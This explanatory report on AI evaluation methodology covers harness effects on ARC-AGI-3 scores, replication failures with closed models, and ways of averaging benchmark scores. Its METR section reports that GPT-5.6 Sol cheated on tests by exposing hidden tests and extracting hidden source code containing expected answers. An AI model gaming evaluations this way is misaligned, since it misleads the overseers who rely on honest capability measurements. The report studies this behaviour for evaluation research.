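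Two evaluators may also run different items under the same benchmark name. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. OpenAI's FrontierMath results for o3 differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290), but it doesn't know which explains the difference.

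### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Before Astra received its two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, OpenAI had investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

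OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. (Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people.)

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, these were the same two features that had helped Sol. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

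| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The effort setting affects the score a lot with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs also cost 34% to 60% less at every effort level.

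The bottom row is puzzling because the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off, when there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. The way the adapter handles the conversation history may matter a great deal on its own, but ARC Prize reports no run with only one of the two memory features. The higher score for "none" than for "low" with the Standard harness is also hard to interpret, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

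After the launch, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web later pointed out the mismatch and acknowledged that it had printed the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Astra played differently under the two harnesses, but scores can also differ widely when a model's behavior is the same and only the scoring rule changes. This happened when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured Sol's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR gives models software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, estimates how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and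 finds the length at which it reaches 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

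| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's score can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then below 16 hours, about 16 hours or above 16 hours, respectively. Once the estimate exceeds the longest tasks in the suite, no harder tasks constrain it, so small changes in the data can move it by hundreds of hours.

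Each treatment relies on a doubtful assumption. METR's usual rule assumes that the model would have failed if it hadn't cheated. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that they were otherwise like the rest, which is unlikely if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. In Sol's case, discarding them also left several informative long tasks with no data. Counting cheating as success treats exploiting a flaw in the test as equivalent to doing the task. If Sol hadn't cheated, the result would presumably have been between 11.3 hours and the estimate of more than 270 hours.

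Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find more or less cheating.

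### Choosing a harness to fit the claim

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, with labels, because they answer different questions. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds a category for tests of safeguards:

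| Claim | Appropriate harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a type of task when the set-up brings out its best performance | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
| System A outperforms system B under shared conditions | One shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared set-up, its cost and its known limitations |
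| Safeguards are sufficient against a particular kind of attack | A set-up that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | Safeguard settings, attack strategy, harness and budget |

The first row of the table is about elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance. Even a serious effort gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. When AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million in its simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a result as performance under that harness and budget rather than as the model's limit.

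OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. For example, if a cyberattack cost $100 per attempt and worked 5% of the time, each success would cost $2,000 on average, which a criminal might well pay despite the low success rate.

A company that wants to predict how a model will perform for its staff should test the model in the harness the staff will use, with the same tools, limits and safeguards. OpenAI's table has no row for this, but OpenAI does ask outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to use them there.

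Epoch AI objects that tuning the harness for each model makes models hard to compare and risks optimizing the harness for the test. A model could then score higher because its developer spent more time on the harness. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score was due to the people who built the harness. This is less of a problem with the Provider Adapter, since its memory features aren't specific to ARC-AGI-3.

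But a common harness isn't neutral either. The one that discarded reasoning put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage because OpenAI trains them to use their earlier reasoning, and it may have hurt other companies' models less. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. It also suggests its own Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding agents, which might put its competitors at a disadvantage. A comparison is more convincing if the evaluator picks several harnesses before seeing any results and the models rank in the same order in all of them.

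### Finding out what the settings were

People often publish scores without saying which harness or settings produced them. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database intended to fix this. As of May 2026, contributors had converted results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. A record shows who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how to read the score. It can also include the model's answer to each item.

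Many of the fields are empty. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results don't identify the platform that ran the model. That figure counts every result equally, so the largest sources dominate it. When they gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, 27% of results on average named the platform and 23% gave the temperature. The database marks missing settings as missing rather than filling in a default. It also keeps conflicting results, so both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores stay visible, as IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains.

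Answers to individual items can reveal causes that an average score doesn't show. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs had no items in common because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows from which the harness picked its examples. In other cases, they couldn't determine the cause because the records didn't include details of how the model was run.

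### Tracing a conflict between two published scores

Suppose an evaluator finds two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% on the leaderboard and 38.3% from OpenAI. The first step is to list the settings that differ.

| Setting | 7.8% | 38.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Semi-private set | Public set |
| Earlier reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept |
| Long conversations | Oldest messages dropped | Summarized |

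The next step is to rerun the test with one setting changed at a time, using enough runs to rule out chance. One intermediate result already exists. Sol scored 13.3% on the public set with the official harness, so changing the items accounts for 5.5 points and the two memory settings together account for the other 25. Separating the effects of the two memory settings would take another run with only one of them changed.

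When two runs differ in two settings, the gain attributed to each setting can depend on which one is changed first. Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness at low effort and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. Raising the effort first adds 45.2 points, and changing the harness then adds another 35.9. Changing the harness first adds 80.5 points, and raising the effort then adds only 0.6. Because the effect of each setting depends on the other, the evaluator needs scores for all four combinations.

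Five differing settings give 32 combinations, which may be too many to run. Starting from each of the two published set-ups and changing each setting on its own takes fewer runs, only ten extra. If a setting has about the same effect from both starting points, its effect probably doesn't depend much on the others.

Often nobody can rerun the test, because the developer has withdrawn the model, the items are private or the original evaluator didn't record the settings. The evaluator should then report the range of scores and the conditions that produced them. For Sol, that would be 8% to 38%, depending on the items and the harness. Averaging the two scores to 23% would be a mistake, since no known set-up produces that result. The range is enough to answer some questions, such as whether Sol matched the average human tester on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%,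 and Sol scored lower with either harness.

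## Replicating findings about systems that are closed, changing and poorly understood

Other people can check a finding about an AI model by repeating the run with nothing changed, recomputing the result from the authors' code and data, testing the same model on new items, or testing other models. All four are called replication, and the technical terms are no clearer. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, calls a result reproducible if another group can get it from the authors' materials. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use the same word for a finding that holds when the same model gets new data. Because usage varies, it is safer to say what changed between the original test and the repeat.

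| Check | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Nothing, as far as the evaluator knows | The result varies from run to run, or someone has changed the model or the server |
| Reproduce from the authors' materials | The team and its machines | The materials are incomplete, or the result depended on something the authors didn't record |
| Test the same model on new items | The items | The finding may be specific to the original items |
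| Test other models | The model | The finding doesn't extend to those models, though it may still be true of the original |

FeedbackEval is a set of 394 Python repair tasks that tests which kind of feedback best helps a model fix faulty code. Its makers found that the output of failed tests helped most. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, reran two models with the original data and scripts. GPT-4o repaired 55.6% of the tasks on average, against 56.4% in the original study, and test output again helped most. The replication had to leave out one experiment because FeedbackEval's makers hadn't published which 100 tasks they had picked at random.

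The team then built 100 faulty Java programs and did not find the same ranking. On logical errors, telling the model only that the code was wrong worked about as well as showing it the test output. But the team had also switched to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and had a language model create all the errors, so it's unclear which change mattered. The ranking may still hold in Java, because test output had beaten the simpler message by only about 3 points for GPT-4o in Python, and 50 Java programs are too few to detect a gap that small.

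### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Repeating a run often fails if the repeat has to produce identical text. At each step, a model calculates a score for every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the output ought to be the same every time. *The Unseen Variable* describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

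The explanation starts with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 both times, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips have the same problem, and bf16, a common number format in AI, stores only two to three significant decimal digits.

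A chip that always adds numbers in the same order always makes the same rounding errors. But servers process requests from many users together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits up sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which changes the order of addition. A prompt's token scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that this varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers. If two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer can diverge.

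Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes this, and with it all 1,000 answers were identical, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. An evaluator running an open model can accept the slowdown, but can't make a company that serves a closed model use the software. Hardware matters too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which both the answers and the accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero changed with the number and type of chips.

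These obstacles to replication don't make a finding false. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the model's text differs. Both the original study and the replication need several runs, because two single runs of an unchanged model can differ by chance.

### Models that change or disappear

A shift larger than the usual spread suggests that something has changed, but outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to find out what. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scores nine companies on what they disclose about the models they serve. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek moved it through ten releases.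 None of the companies gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Six have terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. One person scored the companies from public documents, so the scores measure disclosure and not how often models change.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured changes in models directly. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens. Because batching makes these probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, they flagged a change only when the averages moved far more than usual for that endpoint.

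Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Downloadable weights don't guarantee that a hosted model stays the same, because the company hosting it can change the software, the number format or the model itself. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which fits OpenAI's promise to keep pinned versions stable. However, they tracked those endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, which is too short to rule out about one change per endpoint every two to three years. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and a detected change may not affect any benchmark score.

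A much-repeated example of drift is the fall in the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing, from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study behind these figures explicitly compared different versions of the model, although *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that the fall happened without any version change. The study shows that an update can overturn a finding, but not that OpenAI altered a pinned model.

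Companies also retire models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat a benchmark run on them. The retirement date can depend on the supplier. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September.

### What happened when people tried

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to reproduce papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (October 2025). They began with 85 papers from 2024 that ran experiments with language models, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete, and the team could get only five of the 18 to run. It repeated each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per paper, and checked whether the original numbers fell inside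 the range covering 95% of its own results. It partly reproduced two of the five papers and could not reproduce the other three at all.

Some of the gaps were large. One paper had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but the best of 15 reruns reached 56%. In another paper, a method of adding information to the prompt had improved a model's summaries of code. In the reruns, the method still helped slightly with Java but lowered the scores for Python and PHP.

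The successes also need careful interpretation. For one measure in a paper on detecting security flaws, the reruns ranged from 50% to 82%, so a wide range of original values would have counted as reproduced. In the other partial success, 25 of 32 values fell inside the range, and most of the other seven were only slightly outside it.

The team could not test 64 of the 69 findings, so these counts do not show that those 64 are false. The usual obstacles were missing files, unspecified library versions and faulty code, which also occur in research without AI. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to commercial AI, and they affected at least four of the 18 papers. The sample covers only OpenAI's models and two conferences.

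Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, had more success replicating results on benchmarks that test how well models respond to people seeking mental health support. In these benchmarks, one model writes a reply and a second model grades it. On CounselBench, most of the new scores were within 0.05 of the originals. On MentalBench, the new scores were nearly identical to the originals when the team used the original grader, GPT-4o, on the original models.

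Scores for some other models on MentalBench moved by more than a point. Sprigler and colleagues think this is probably because the versions available now behave differently from the ones in the original study. These were open-weight models, including Qwen-3, so the original weights may still exist. The team asked the original researchers where they had got the weights and received no reply.

No one could fully reproduce a third benchmark, MentalChat16K, because the companies had retired its grading models. When Sprigler and colleagues substituted newer ones, the same replies scored lower on nearly every measure, with some of the largest drops in empathy and active listening. When a benchmark relies on a commercial grader, new scores can therefore stop being comparable with old ones, even if the items and the tested models are still available.

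### Why a failure rarely identifies its cause

GPT-4's translation score may have fallen from 80% to about 52% because the reproducers had to guess the model version, because they had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, or because the original figure was wrong. In an older science, theory would help rule out some possible causes. A chemist repeating an experiment knows that the temperature of the flask matters and the color of the bench doesn't. There is no accepted theory for predicting which details matter with language models, and some that do are ones few people would have guessed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which changing only the formatting of a prompt moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

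An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. An evaluator is 70% confident in a finding, and a replication differs from the original in five details, each with a 10% chance of mattering. If the finding is true and none of the details matters, the result recurs 95% of the time. Otherwise it recurs 20% of the time, by luck. The chance that none of the five matters is $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$, so even a true finding fails to recur with probability

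$$0.59 \times 0.05 + 0.41 \times 0.80 \approx 0.36.$$

A false finding fails with probability 0.80. After a failure, the evaluator's confidence should therefore be

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.36}{0.7 \times 0.36 + 0.3 \times 0.80} \approx 51\%.$$

If a theory had ruled out all five details in advance, the same failure would have lowered it to 13%.

A successful replication is also hard to interpret because it still shares many features with the original, such as the prompt template, the programming language and the type of task. Without a theory, researchers cannot tell which of those features the result depends on, and can only find out how far it extends by changing them and testing again.

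### One model is one draw

A released model is one of many that the same training process could have produced. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a problem they called underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. When they trained image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, accuracy hardly varied on ordinary test images but varied much more on some kinds of distorted images.

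Language models fine-tuned on the same data can get similar scores on a standard test but very different scores on another. In the 2020 paper *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, where, for example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

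Later work on training from scratch is more reassuring. In 2025, the PolyPythias project trained 45 language models with new seeds and found that training mostly went the same way, apart from a few outliers. However, those models were tiny by current standards. Fixing the seed also wouldn't remove the variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites studies in which numerical noise during training made results vary about as much as a new seed did.

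Chance differences between training runs matter when someone claims that a training method makes models better at something. If the evidence is one model trained with the method and one without, further testing only measures those two models more precisely. Finding out how much of the gap between them is due to chance would take more training runs, which are extremely expensive for frontier models. These differences don't matter for a claim about one released model, since that model is what people use.

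### Why twenty models can count as two

Evaluators who can't retrain a model often test a finding on many released models instead. But these models learn from overlapping web data, and many are modified versions of others. MentalChat16K's comparison, for instance, includes Vicuna and Zephyr alongside the Meta and Mistral AI models they are based on.

The correction is the one for items that come in groups. Suppose $n$ models each give an estimate of the same effect, and any two estimates have correlation $\rho$. The average is then only as precise as one from

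$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 20 models and $\rho = 0.5$, that is $20/10.5 \approx 1.9$. Adding more such models barely helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 2. Even with $\rho = 0.1$, the 20 models count as only about seven.

Choosing models from different families helps more. If the correlation of 0.5 holds only within a family and the families are independent, 20 models from four families of five count as 6.7 independent models. Real families share data and methods, so they aren't fully independent and 6.7 is a best case. The correlation $\rho$ also depends on the finding, and an evaluator with only a few families can't estimate it well.

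### Is exact repetition worth the trouble?

Some researchers would reply that exact repetition matters less than robustness, which means getting similar findings from different models. They can point to studies in which paid crowds label political texts. Nobody can recruit the same workers twice, yet the combined labels come close to expert judgment whoever does the work. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling argued in 2024 that the output of closed language models can't be regenerated exactly and isn't robust either, because the results depend too much on which model produced them.

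Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but object that the comparison was between several different models and a single pool of workers, which will vary less. An open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own machines varied less than the workers did. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend running a varied set of models and reporting how much the models agree.

The reply is convincing for general claims. If a way of prompting helps models from five companies, it hardly matters that nobody can rerun the retired model on which someone first noticed it. On the three mental health benchmarks, changing the graders changed the scores, but the tested models stayed in much the same order, with the best and worst almost always in the same places. The finding that model A gives better replies than model B is therefore more durable than the finding that model A scores 8.2.

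Repeating a test on other models doesn't work for checking claims about a particular system. A regulator who wants to know whether one model can help with a cyberattack learns little from the average result of five others. Results can also agree across models because of a shared mistake, such as a faulty answer key or a grader that favors long answers. When results differ across models, someone still has to reproduce the original result to find out whether it was correct.

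### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to use a pinned version of a model and report its full name. The study is then unaffected if the provider moves a general name to a new model halfway through. But the provider can still retire the pinned version, and outsiders have to trust that it doesn't change. Replicate, a company that hosts models, does better by labeling each deployment with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and keeping older deployments available.

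Baltes and 21 colleagues also ask researchers to keep logs of their sessions with a model. With the saved outputs, others can check the grading and statistics after the model is no longer available, or have a new grader score the same answers, but they can't find out how the model would have handled a new item.

The same guidelines call for including an open-weight model as a baseline. Such a model comes closest to a permanent test subject, provided the researchers save the exact file and run it themselves. The open-weight models that Chauvin and colleagues found had changed were hosted copies, and MentalBench shows what can happen when a paper gives only a model's name. Even a preserved open model is evidence about a closed one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

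For general claims, evaluators can write down the model families, items, settings and criterion for success before running any tests. Otherwise a team could try six families and report only the one that worked. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in six tests is 26%. A plan made in advance prevents this selective reporting, but it can cover only models that exist when the team runs the tests.

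A finding could also have an expiry date, after which readers should treat it as a historical result until someone repeats the test. For a pinned model, the retirement date is an upper limit. For hosted models in general, a shorter period seems appropriate, because Chauvin and colleagues detected 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes come at a steady rate, an average endpoint has a 65% chance of going six months without one and a 42% chance of going a year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, which hosts open models, so one period won't suit every provider.

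An evaluator can also watch for changes and retest when one appears. Hourly monitoring with the one-letter prompt would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. This method works only if the provider returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

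## Averaging scores across benchmarks

The obvious way to combine several benchmarks is to average whatever scores each model has. If some cells are blank, this can put the models in the wrong order, as in this invented table:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | – | 82.5 |
| B | – | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| C | 90 | – | 20 | 55 |

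A's average is 27.5 points higher than B's, yet B beat A by 10 points on the only benchmark they share. A's average is higher because A skipped the hard benchmark and B skipped the easy one. B and C have the same average, although B beat C on the hard benchmark. On the benchmarks that each pair shares, the scores consistently rank B first, A second and C third.

Counting blanks as zeros still puts A first, with 55 against 36.7 for B and C. Averaging only shared benchmarks would avoid the problem, but no benchmark was taken by all three models. A better method is to subtract each benchmark's average score (92.5, 75 and 25) before averaging. A then scores 1.25 points below average, B 5 points above and C 3.75 below, which matches the head-to-head results. But a benchmark's average depends on which models took it, and if only strong models take the hard one, a decent score on it looks poor.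 Statistical models that estimate the missing scores can correct for this. Even with a full table, an evaluator has to decide which kind of average to take.

### Points on different scales

The arithmetic mean of $n$ scores is

$$\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_n}{n}.$$

One point counts the same on every benchmark and at every level, so a model can make up for any weakness with the same number of points elsewhere. Whether that is fair depends on the scales. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25%, so only 75 points of the scale measure anything. On other tests a perfect model would fall short of 100% because some of the answer keys are wrong. An evaluator can correct for both with

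$$s' = \frac{s-g}{c-g},$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing and $c$ is the ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could get.

Correcting for guessing can change which model leads. In an invented example, one model scores 40% on a four-option test and 50% on a test with open answers, and a second model scores 52% and 36%. The first model has the higher average, 45% to 44%. The correction lowers their four-option scores to 20% and 36%, which puts the second model ahead, 36% to 35%. The ceiling is harder to correct for because $c$ is unknown until someone checks the answer keys.

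Some results have no natural 0% or 100%. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, on which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September, includes a benchmark of office work called AA-Briefcase. It is graded partly by comparing two models' documents side by side, and models receive an Elo rating. To fit this rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and gives the result 15% of the weight. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index, but would add 1.5 if the divisor were 1,000.

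### Penalizing a weak area

Suppose one model scores 90 and 10 on two benchmarks and another scores 45 on both. The arithmetic mean favors the uneven model, 50 to 45. The geometric mean,

$$(s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n},$$

favors the even one, 45 to 30. It rewards equal percentage gains instead of equal point gains, so going from 10 to 20 helps as much as going from 45 to 90.

Both are cases of the generalized mean,

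$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p+s_2^p+\dots+s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

in which the exponent $p$ sets how far a strength can offset a weakness. At $p=0$ the formula doesn't work directly, but it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches zero.

| Exponent $p$ | Name | Scores 90 and 10 | Scores 45 and 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | – | 40 | 45 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 45 |
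| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 45 |
| Toward −∞ | Lowest score | 10 | 45 |

The uneven model leads only if $p$ is above about 0.74. An evaluator can't work out which $p$ to use from the scores, since that depends on what the average is for.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies this family of means to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas of human ability, where 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) The last column averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

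| Model | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Average over $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The collapse comes from scores of zero, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. To avoid the collapse, Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one millionth, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on that choice. With ten areas, a floor a thousand times higher would multiply the geometric mean by $1000^{1/10}$, or about 2. With the original floor, raising the memory score from 0% to 30% would lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55 and the arithmetic mean by three points.

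Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that GPT-5's 24 is closer than 58 to the 10% to 18% it scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. A better argument is that one weak ability can keep a model from finishing a job. If a job has two steps and a model succeeds at them independently 90% and 10% of the time, it finishes the job 9% of the time. A model that succeeds at each step 45% of the time finishes it about 20% of the time. Multiplying the step rates ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean, so its penalty for uneven scores is justified when a job needs every ability and the scores roughly track success at each step.

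Penalizing uneven scores isn't justified when people can choose a different model for each task. Someone who needs only the first ability should take the model that scores 90 on it. For dangerous abilities, the penalty should be reversed, because a model that scores 90 on cyberattacks and 10 on biology is more worrying than one that scores 45 on both. An evaluator would want a large positive $p$, which pushes the mean toward the highest score.

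A low score also has to reflect a weakness in the model, not just a hard test. Fourati's other example uses 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report on Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores are not measured against a human standard. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 on the arithmetic mean but trails by 39.7 to 42.3 on the geometric mean. The reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean too, by about 46 to 43. So a problem with the harness on that one test could have decided which model ranked higher on the geometric mean.

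### Ranks and win rates

Evaluators can avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. If $r_{mj}$ is model $m$'s rank on benchmark $j$, its mean rank over $n$ benchmarks is

$$\bar r_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{mj}.$$

The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all benchmarks. With $M$ models, no ties and no blank cells, it equals

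$$w_m = \frac{M-\bar r_m}{M-1},$$

so the two methods always give the same order. Both reward beating many competitors on many benchmarks, and both ignore the margin. GPT-5.1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of those 17 benchmarks, and its loss by 33 points on ScreenSpot-Pro counts no more than its win by 0.8 points on a test of common sense.

A less obvious drawback of ranks is that they depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five benchmarks, so X leads with a mean rank of 1.4 to Y's 1.6. If model Z is added, and comes third on those three benchmarks and between Y and X on the other two, X's mean rank becomes 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6. Y now leads, although neither model's scores have changed.

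| Model | Ranks without Z | Mean rank | Ranks with Z | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| Y | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| Z | – | – | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

Y now ranks first, although neither X nor Y has any new scores. Z scores lower than Y on every benchmark, so Y's developer could move Y into first place by submitting a slightly worse version of it.

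In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real data from HELM. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude, Claude fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Adding one model could flip the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

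### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer way of combining ranks can't remove every such problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that carries over if benchmarks are the voters and models are the candidates. With at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a coherent overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings on the benchmarks.
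- If one model beats another on every benchmark, it also beats it overall.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.
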